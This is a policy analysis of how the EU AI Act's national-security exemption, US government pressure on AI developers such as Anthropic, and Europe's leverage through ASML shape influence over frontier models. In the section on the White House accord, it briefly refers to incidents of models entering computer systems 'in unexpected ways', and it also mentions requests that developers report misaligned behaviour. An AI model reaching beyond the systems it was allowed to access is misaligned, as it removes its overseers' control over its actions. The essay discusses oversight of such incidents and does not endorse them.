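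The CJEU disagreed. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, which dealt with the French and Belgian laws, it held that the directive applied because the laws imposed duties on private companies. A state's security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The court reached the same conclusion about the British law in *Privacy International*. The directive does not apply if a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing such duties on companies.

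Governments still kept some of the power they wanted. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a state facing a serious threat to national security could order companies to store everyone's data for a limited period, if a court or an independent body could review the order. Governments could not order such storage as a routine precaution.

Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act contradicts these rulings by exempting private companies along with governments. She regards the rulings as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act. But governments have a good reply based on the 2020 judgment. In 2006 the same court had held that the EU's 1995 data-protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government for counter-terrorism. In 2020 it explained that the 1995 directive had excluded all data processing for security purposes, whoever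 carried it out, whereas the electronic-privacy directive excluded only "activities of the State". The AI Act's wording is much closer to that of the 1995 directive.

EU lawmakers can therefore probably exempt companies if they do so expressly, as they did for AI systems. A developer that claims the same exemption for a model has a weaker case because it would have to rely mainly on member states' general powers over national security. The 2020 rulings show that a security purpose alone does not exempt a company from EU law.

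### Three cases

Suppose a developer sells a model, together with the software for using it, only to the Dutch defence ministry. The product is an AI system for exclusively military purposes, so the Act's rules for systems, including its bans on certain practices, do not apply. The developer's duties as a provider of the model are open to dispute. If the Act is read literally, they all apply, including the duty to publish a summary of the training content.

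Governments are very unlikely to have meant to make companies publish training summaries for military models. That supports reading the exemption as covering models, although lawmakers could easily have added the word "models" and did not. Even if the exemption does not cover models, the Commission would struggle to inspect one that runs only on a ministry's classified network. A model supplied to the Pentagon and never placed on the EU market would not need an exemption.

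A commercial model that an army also uses is a much easier case. Only the army's use is exempt, so the developer has all the usual duties and the AI Office keeps its powers over the model. The Office therefore learns about the model's capabilities without learning how the army uses it, and it has no say over the army's targets or orders.

A company that supplies both civilian and national-security customers can sell both the same version, one that complies with the Act, because the recital allows an army to use a system that the Act covers. Vogiatzoglou expects such companies to need at least two versions, one compliant and one not, but a second is necessary only if the army wants something the Act forbids or wants the safeguards removed. Incident reporting is a harder problem, because if a model contributes to a death during a military operation, the developer might never hear of it, or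 secrecy laws might prevent the developer from telling the Office.

In the third case, a developer offers a version with fewer safeguards only to vetted security partners. Vetting does not make the version exempt, because the exemption depends on its purpose. A bank that uses the model to repair its own servers is protecting itself, which hardly fits the CJEU's definition of national security. If the developer markets the version to banks as well as intelligence agencies, its purpose is no longer exclusively national security and the Act applies. The Commission's treatment of Europol and Frontex suggests that ENISA's work would not be exempt either.

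If all the partners are intelligence agencies, this case resembles the sale to the defence ministry, except that the version may be the developer's commercial model with some safeguards removed. If the developer treats the two as the same model, it can hardly leave this version out of its risk assessment, but if it treats them as separate models, it could argue that it has no obligations to the AI Office for this version. A developer that keeps the version out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, does not need to make either argument.

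### Whether better models widen the gap

If better models are more useful to armies, a larger share of their use will be exempt. But the developer's duties stay the same as long as it also sells the model to European businesses, even if the military share of the model's use rises from, say, 5% to 40%. Those duties come into doubt only if the developer stops selling the model commercially.

Developers are unlikely to build a whole frontier model only for national security, because they would have to recover its costs from a few governments. Vogiatzoglou doubts that such systems would be profitable, and notes that useful AI tends to start with commercial suppliers before it reaches armies. The exempt share of AI is more likely to grow through special versions of commercial models, since a developer can adapt one for an intelligence agency at a small fraction of the cost of training a new model.

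*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Article 2 but left the national-security exclusion in paragraph 3 unchanged. Governments could still stretch the exclusion in practice, because more capable models make it easier to describe a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign as a threat to the state. The CJEU distinguishes national security from ordinary public security mainly by how serious and specific the threat is, and Vogiatzoglou points out that a company cannot easily judge this when it puts a product on sale. She expects some member states to push the exclusion's limits and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent.

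In that case the Commission would lose influence to national governments, which are also European rule-makers. A defence ministry can set conditions on safety tests or data storage in its contracts, although a single ministry has much less to offer a developer than the whole EU market does. The third premise therefore overstates Europe's loss if it implies that Europeans have no say over any exempt use.

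The exemptions might also make other countries less likely to copy the Act. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, examines nine kinds of malicious AI use and finds that the Act barely addresses four, including autonomous weapons and military use. It argues that such gaps make the Act less valuable as a model for foreign lawmakers. That is doubtful for military AI, because the states that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention agreed on similar exemptions, and fewer countries would probably have copied a law that restricted military AI.

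Faster progress could widen the gap if security agencies get new models before anyone else. Suppose developers give them each model six weeks early. If a better model appears every 24 weeks, only the agencies have the best model for a quarter of the time. If one appears every eight weeks, that rises to three quarters, even though every model eventually goes on sale and comes fully under the Act.

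## The US government's growing control over its AI developers

The United States has no general law on frontier AI, but in 2026 its government used procurement and export laws against Anthropic, tested models before release, agreed on safety terms with six companies and created a task force under its intelligence chief. These measures are the main evidence for the fourth premise, that the developers' home country increasingly controls them. Some measures bind companies much more firmly than others, and only some affect foreign regulators.

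### The dispute over military use

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the department insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The company says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

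In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court's opinion for the dates, reports that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and that the company refused on 26 February.

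The government had little leverage over Anthropic as a customer. Fortune (2026) put the contract at about $200 million, roughly 1% of the company's annual revenue. Contracts with all government agencies bring in less than 1%, according to the company's prospectus, as reported by Reuters in Mint (*Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*). Before the end of February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, but the direct loss to the company was small. No AI law gave him this power, so he relied on his authority over the agencies.

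On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". This could hurt Anthropic more than the department's previous step because it also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

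Hegseth's earlier online announcement was much broader than the designation itself. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, his words would have forced Nvidia, which does business with the military, to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Under the designation, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

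None of this stopped Anthropic from selling to Europeans or answering their regulators. The AI Act does not cover systems supplied only for military use, so Hegseth's demand did not conflict with it either. But the dispute was about safeguards, and if Washington ever objected to one that the AI Act required in the commercial version of a model, the developer could not satisfy both Washington and the EU with one product.

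### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The department had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
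| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation upheld, request for a rehearing pending |

The California judge also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. But the majority in Washington held that the company's refusal of a contract term, rather than its public advocacy on AI safety, had prompted the designation.

According to Mondaq's summary, the D.C. Circuit majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model after delivery. The majority also excused the department's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation, reasoning that following it would not have changed the decision.

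Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that this reading turns a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The objection has some force because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government could use the same reasoning against any of them. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

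The lawsuits count against a simple version of the fourth premise. An American developer refused its government's demand, sued and won one of two cases. But the department did not wait for the courts, and by mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, while Quartz described the following months as "less a corporate crisis than a coming-out party". Anthropic may have lost that much, but it grew so fast in 2026 that the blacklisting did not threaten its survival.

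### The June export restrictions

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau generally acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Until then, the US government had used export controls in AI mostly to restrict chips and the machines that make them.

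The order applied by nationality, so it covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Frankfurt. A developer can block a country by checking where users connect from, but a company's account does not normally record the citizenship of every employee who uses it. Anthropic could not separate Americans from everyone else, so it disabled both models for all customers.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June, after the company agreed new cybersecurity safeguards and testing procedures with federal agencies. Anthropic then put the models back on sale.

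Within 18 days, the US government had obtained extra safeguards on models that Anthropic sells around the world. Three months after gaining its own enforcement powers, the European Commission was still sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. European officials also could not bring the models back, because the AI Act does not let the Commission make a developer keep selling a model. The order also delayed the access Anthropic had offered to ENISA.

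The episode is the strongest evidence for the fourth premise. It is clearly linked to capability, because the government restricted Anthropic's newest models but not its older ones. The evidence would be stronger if the government had kept the restrictions or extended them to each new generation, but it accepted safeguards instead and let Anthropic sell the models abroad again.

### Federal testing before release

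The June agreement gave federal agencies a part in testing Anthropic's models. By October, the company had listed a White House framework for unreleased models among its business risks, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

CAISI, the government's testing centre, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows the administration's habit of calling AI "super intelligence". The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that the centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. The firm expects Congress to ask what evaluations the centre still does and how changes of leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

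Federal testing seems to rest on agreements with the companies, since no federal statute requires them to submit models before release. But the government can more easily get an agreement from a company that has already had to disable two models. Anthropic warns in its filing that the export controls could return, and a developer that refused a test would increase that risk.

This arrangement affects foreign testers more than foreign rules. If the US government insists on testing first, as it briefly did in September, testers elsewhere, such as the UK's AISI, get a model later. By then the developer may have fixed the problems US testers found and set a launch date, which leaves other governments less chance to change anything.

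The US government also has limited capacity to test AI models. CAISI is too small to examine every leading model closely, so it may slow the release of models abroad without learning much about them. If European testers get access, they could still find faults that CAISI missed.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding, but in December Semafor still called it "nonbinding" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

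Officials and companies agreed the first deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce internal controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls;
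- by the same date, it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The White House's statement mentions no penalty for missing a date. A company that ignored the accord would still risk displeasing the president, though that risk is hard to measure. Anthropic warns in its filing that its views on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts or visa trouble for its staff. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies, including Anthropic.

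The accord could help European regulators. Its controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", and the AI Office has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the same problem since the summer's incidents. The Office could request an auditor's report under Article 91 if the report showed whether a developer was complying with the AI Act.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

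The Justice Department has formed its own task force, which is the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The underlying memorandum lists misuse by foreign states among the threats.

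Both bodies coordinate powers the government already had, but putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees frontier AI as a security matter, as the fourth premise predicts. The appointment may also make cooperation harder for the AI Office, because intelligence agencies share information mainly with trusted allies and under secrecy rules. But the force was only two months old in early December, and nothing it has announced restricts what developers may tell foreign regulators.

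### Answering to two governments

A developer can usually obey both the US government and the EU. For example, it can send the AI Office a safety report and undergo a US federal test without breaking either's laws. It can't obey both when one forbids what the other demands, as would happen if the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign officials technical details that the Commission had requested under Article 91.

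The company would obey Washington, and leave Europe if the Commission insisted, because the US government has more power over it. The Commission could fine the company and close the European market to it. The US government could stop the company from selling a model to anyone, as it did in June, and has jurisdiction over its headquarters and much of its staff.

A government gets its way more easily if it can stop a company operating than if it is only a customer, even an important one. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits this reasoning. It refused Hegseth when he threatened a contract worth about 1% of its revenue, but when the Commerce Department restricted its newest models, it complied before arguing.

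Such conflicts have been rare, however. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the AI Office's first formal requests, and the US government is not known to have objected. European influence would fall in this way only if the US government forbade more and more of what the AI Act requires. That could happen if it began treating the test results or inner workings of the best models as secrets.

The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic had to consult Washington before sharing Mythos with foreign governments. If it did, American officials could decide what European testers saw without issuing any order. In May the White House opposed giving Mythos to more organisations, yet at the end of that month Anthropic invited ENISA to use it. Either the White House had agreed to this, or its opposition did not bind the company.

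The June order then gave Washington a legal veto. On 1 July, the day after the order ended, the Commission said it would "intensify" its talks with Anthropic, MLex reported. That ENISA had to keep waiting does not prove that Anthropic was asking Washington's permission, since the two sides had not agreed terms before the order either. The episode shows only that Washington could stop the sharing and did so for 18 days. A formal duty to consult Washington even when no such order is in force would be much stronger evidence for the fourth premise.

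### A reason to look for other suppliers

Sudden restrictions also harm the country that imposes them. A European bank that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it in June through no fault of its own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such measures could damage its reputation among current and potential customers.

Buying from a second American developer would protect the bank against an order aimed at one company, but not if Washington restricted several at once. Within days of the order, press reports described similar pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Mistral's models would be safer in this respect, as would a model that the bank downloads and runs on its own servers, which nobody can switch off from abroad. However, the bank might have to accept a weaker model, and the better the American models become, the more it gives up.

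There is no sign yet that customers left in large numbers. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing fast in the quarter after the restrictions, but the total does not show what happened in Europe.

If Europeans did move to other suppliers, the EU would have more control over the AI that Europeans use, since Mistral can hardly leave its home market. But American developers would earn less in Europe and have less to lose by leaving, so the EU would have less leverage over the most capable models. The threat of losing European customers could still restrain the US government, because it gives the developers a reason to lobby against further restrictions.

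### After the midterm elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026) argues in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that this gives governments abroad a stronger counterweight to a president whose decisions affect their access to American technology. From January, Democrats can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale expects them to examine the Commerce Department's decisions on chip exports and the Defense Department's dealings with frontier developers.

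Leading House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report misaligned behaviour and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). That matches the shortest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice. The request has no legal force, but a committee with subpoena power could follow it up. The EU's AI Office could also read anything Congress publishes.

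New laws are less certain. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. But Trump has described himself as "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*), and his administration has opposed binding safety rules.

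WilmerHale counted 55 Democratic seats in the Senate and 256 in the House, with a few races undecided. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about five Republicans. To override a veto, they would need about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Some Republicans support safety rules, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills from both parties that would require frontier developers to follow a risk management framework. The firm adds that Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members arrive.

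The elections may therefore change the form of American control more than its extent. Congress could make it politically harder for the president to issue sudden orders like June's, while adding permanent duties for developers. Federal audits and incident reports would resemble what the AI Act already requires, so companies would have less reason to resist the European versions. The AI Office would probably get better information but have less influence of its own, because companies would be making many of the same changes for Washington.

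## Market access against military value

A developer that dislikes a European rule compares the cost of complying with what it earns in Europe. If the US government believes that AI will determine who wins wars, it may consider losing those earnings worthwhile to keep its lead over China. The EU could then have plenty of leverage over the developer but very little over the US government, which can order the developer not to comply.

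### Comparing lost sales with security

Suppose American developers together earn $40 billion a year from AI in the EU, about four times Anthropic's sales there if Europe provides 15% of its revenue. Losing all those sales would cost the developers the equivalent of 4% of US military spending, which was $997 billion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, consumed 0.4% of US GDP, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The same share of an economy of about $30 trillion would be $120 billion, three times the assumed EU sales.

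A government that cared only about sales and security would let its companies lose the European market if

p × V > L

Here L is the value of the lost sales, V is the value the government places on military dominance, and p is how much the European rule would reduce the government's chance of achieving it. If L is $40 billion and V is $10 trillion, the expected military loss outweighs the lost sales when the rule reduces that chance by more than 0.4 percentage points. If AI offers only a modest advantage worth $200 billion, the rule would have to reduce the chance by more than 20 points.

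The value of p depends on the rule. Giving the AI Office a safety report hardly affects who would win a war, but a rule that exposed a model's design or delayed the model for months might. So even a government that expected AI to decide wars could let its companies follow most of the AI Act.

The comparison with defence spending does not show what the government would pay for a lead in AI, because that budget covers everything from salaries to submarines. The losses would also fall on the companies the government relies on to develop frontier models. If developers spend half of their European revenue on new models, losing $40 billion would leave them $20 billion less for that work, although they could move the chips that had served European customers to research.

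American policy towards China suggests that both sales and security matter. The US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would press allies to join the US in denying China chipmaking equipment. The bill describes AI as "transforming military affairs and the balance of power". American companies would lose sales too. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) notes that the American equipment maker Applied Materials earns a larger share of its revenue in China than its Dutch competitor ASML does. But similar bills had stalled for more than a year. The US government has also let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

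### The claim that AI could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a lead in AI could be militarily decisive in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to take over AI research and make about a decade of progress in a year or less. They would then speed up weapons research, so a country months ahead in AI could soon be many years ahead in weapons. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with much better technology defeated Iraq's large army and lost few soldiers. He predicts that the US government will have its own project to build such systems by 2027 or 2028.

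Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for instance by using a cyberweapon to destroy their infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could prevent that retaliation too. AI might make this possible by locating the rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by improving missile defences enough to stop whatever they fired.

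*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state is unlikely to reach an AI monopoly unopposed, because its rivals would sabotage the project first, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that such threats could slow AI development but argues that they probably could not stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

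Another objection is that a lead in AI may be too short to matter militarily. Suppose one country has a powerful model six months before its rival, and each needs two years to turn the model into weapons. The leader would then have the weapons to itself for only six months, and the rival would have had two years to notice, steal or prepare. Aschenbrenner's answer would be that the leader's AI speeds up its research, so the lead grows during those two years. But even a long lead may not be decisive. Only the US had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

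Europe's leverage depends on what the US government believes about AI's military value, even if that belief is wrong. A government that expected a strategic monopoly would not be moved by lost sales. The claims in the MATCH Act are much weaker than Aschenbrenner's, though, and the US government lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, so it has not behaved as if a few weeks of foreign access could lose it a war.

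### Encryption, satellite navigation and nuclear inspections

States have gained influence over militarily important technologies whose development others led. In the early 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could sell 128-bit encryption at home but could generally export only 40-bit versions. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used idle machines to decrypt a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days.

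Other countries could offer strong encryption of their own. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. Foreign governments could also withhold support for key escrow, an American proposal for a third party to hold copies of users' keys for the authorities. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it in 1997. The US dropped most of its export limits on encryption in 2000. Foreign competition had weakened the security case for the limits, since a foreign army could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Lobbying by American software companies and court rulings won by privacy campaigners also contributed.

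In AI, substitutes for American models would have to come from Mistral or from the Chinese companies that publish their models. As long as those models trail the best American ones, a US restriction still denies foreigners something they can't get elsewhere. If those models caught up, a restriction would mostly cost American companies sales.

The EU and the US disagreed over Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, because the EU planned to put Galileo's encrypted signal on the same frequencies as a new military signal of the American system, GPS. The US wanted to be able to jam an enemy's navigation signals in a war, but jamming Galileo's encrypted signal would also have jammed the new GPS one. In the agreement of June 2004, the EU changed its signal, the US accepted Galileo, and the two sides agreed on a common civilian signal that would let one receiver use both systems.

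The US wanted the EU to change Galileo's signal, and the EU could have refused. The EU had not yet launched a Galileo satellite, but a credible plan to build the system was enough to give it influence. A European frontier model might likewise give the EU influence before it was finished, but a credible plan would cost far more. The Commission expected at the time that Galileo would cost less than 4 billion euros to build, while Anthropic alone has computing commitments of nearly $900 billion.

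Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. They could refuse to sign, and the treaty would have been worth much less without countries such as West Germany and Japan. States without nuclear weapons helped write the model inspection agreement in 1970 and 1971. West Germany and Japan had large civil nuclear industries and worried that inspectors would disrupt work or expose trade secrets. The agreement limited routine inspections to certain "strategic points" where inspectors could track nuclear material.

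But these states were mainly shaping inspections of their own facilities. The nuclear powers' military programmes stayed outside the system, whereas the EU wants to inspect the leaders' technology. The nuclear case is a better precedent for rules on where AI chips go. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments and track inventories so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot get advanced chips. That would need cooperation from many countries without a frontier developer, which could ask for something in return.

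### ASML's lithography machines

Europe's most valuable asset in AI is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. It also dominates the market for deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, an older type that can still make some AI chips, though slowly and with more waste.

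Demand for these machines rises with spending on AI. ASML (2026) reported sales of 11.7 billion euros for July to September, 55% more than a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The company expects demand to exceed its planned output in 2027 and 2028. If better models keep needing more chips, this European asset should become more valuable as AI improves, which counts against the argument that Europe's influence must fall.

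*Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, recommends building on such strengths, an approach it calls "sovereignty through indispensability". It argues that controlling a product others cannot do without gives Europe a say when other powers want to act and lets it credibly threaten retaliation. US controls on lithography exports to China, for example, only work if the Dutch cooperate.

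The Dutch government would find it difficult to use ASML's machines to influence American AI developers. ASML sells to chipmakers, and Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of its equipment sales in the third quarter, compared with 13% for the US. Blocking deliveries to pressure Washington would first hurt mostly Taiwanese and Korean companies. The machines already in their factories would keep running, so developers would feel the effects only later.

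Refusing to service installed machines would do more damage, but the damage would also take time to appear. If ASML stopped maintaining the machines, Chinese factories would begin to produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

### What the Netherlands and the EU can restrict

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation lists goods with both civilian and military uses that need an export licence, but national authorities decide whether to grant one. The Dutch government, not the Commission, can therefore refuse to let ASML export an EUV machine. The regulation also lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Neither reason easily covers bargaining for access to American AI models, although governments can interpret security broadly. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty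 Through Trade Measures* notes that the Dutch also cited technological leadership when they announced new controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

*Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024) proposes using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows the EU to restrict trade with a country that uses economic pressure to force a policy change. The EU could consider it if the US threatened tariffs over the AI Act, but not simply because an American developer refused to let ENISA test a model.

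Schenk (2026), in *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond*, wants member states to pool their export controls so that retaliation would not fall on the Netherlands alone. Bruegel suggests a compromise in which governments would consult one another and receive the Commission's opinion but keep the final decision. EU governments showed some unity on 30 November 2026, when their trade ministers discussed the MATCH Act. The EU's trade commissioner said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and a French minister promised a response if the law harmed European companies, according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. But the officials were defending ASML's freedom to sell and made no demands about AI models.

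### How American rules reach ASML

US export law can cover a product made in Europe. Under the de minimis rule, the law normally applies if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of the product's value. The US lowered this threshold to zero for some lithography machines in 2023. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American control to goods that foreign companies make with US technology or software, even if the goods contain no American parts.

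ASML's machines are easy to bring under these rules. The light source in every EUV machine comes from Cymer, a manufacturer ASML owns in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The US also depends on Europe, since Cymer needs lasers from the German company Trumpf, and only Zeiss, also German, can make the mirrors.

The two governments have tightened controls on sales to China in turn.

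| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Declines to renew ASML's licence to export EUV machines to China |
| October 2022 | US | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the most precise DUV immersion machines |
| October 2023 | US | Claims control over less precise DUV immersion machines destined for advanced chip production |
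| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for those machines, which ends the American claim to control them |
| December 2024 | US | Restricts re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The MATCH Act would go further. As introduced, it would give allied governments 150 days, extendable by 90, to match American restrictions on selling and servicing equipment. If they didn't, the US would extend its own controls to their companies' machines. In early December 2026, Congress was deciding whether to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

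For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AISI, asked former American and Dutch officials whether ASML had given the Netherlands leverage in the negotiations of 2022 to 2024. Some of what happened looked like leverage. The US restricted its own toolmakers first, which one of its officials publicly called a "down payment", and ASML kept shipping DUV machines to China for months after a deal in January 2023. But the two governments had agreed on that timetable in advance, and the US would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to work.

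None of the former American officials said they had held back for fear of Dutch retaliation. Most of their restraint came from the Biden administration's commitment to alliances, so an administration that valued allies less would have had less reason to hold back. Some had also worried that European companies would replace American parts to escape US control. The Centre for European Reform (2024) gave that fear more weight and considered European cooperation essential because of it. But replacing the San Diego light source would take years, so the possibility of replacement protects ASML more in the long run than in a crisis.

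The Netherlands might do better by threatening to relax its controls on exports of chipmaking machines to China. Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* argues that even hinting at this would shift the balance of leverage. But the US could apply its own rules to the same machines, as it did in October 2023, and the MATCH Act would require it to.

### What retaliation would cost

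Dylan sets three conditions for leverage of this kind. The stronger country must be unable to replace the product easily, it must lose more than the supplier does, and the supplier must be able to withstand retaliation, at least for a while. Only the first clearly holds for ASML. If the US withheld its technology, ASML could not build EUV machines, which brought in 4.1 billion euros in the third quarter of 2026. ASML paid its suppliers 16 billion euros in 2024, and they are mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds that the US could fine the company or seize its assets.

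American pressure can extend beyond chips. *The Limits of Leverage* points out that the Netherlands also depends on the US for cloud computing, financial infrastructure and military protection. Van der Lugt claims that the US government brought up its support for Ukraine during the talks on DUV machines.

Giving in to Washington is also expensive. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China would reduce the company's revenue by 14–15%, or roughly 6.5 billion euros at its expected 2026 sales. China might also retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports of the company's chips, which alarmed Europe's car industry, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

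These costs make it hard to believe that the EU would cut off ASML's machines just to get better incident reports. An exchange would be more plausible. The US wants European help in keeping chipmaking equipment from China, and the EU could ask for early access to restricted models in return. Washington would lose little by agreeing, at least for models it does not regard as military secrets. European help would matter less once the MATCH Act let the US impose the controls itself, but American officials would still prefer that the Dutch government enforce them willingly.

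### When security outweighs the market

Rule-makers lose most of the influence that market access gives them if the US government believes that a lead of a few months is decisive and that China is close behind. The government would then have reason to keep the best American models from foreign testers and to forbid developers from revealing how the models work, regardless of lost sales. It would also have more reason to take control of European suppliers than to bargain with them. The MATCH Act's sponsors already justify their demands on allies partly by AI's military importance, so better models may increase the pressure on ASML as well as making it more valuable.

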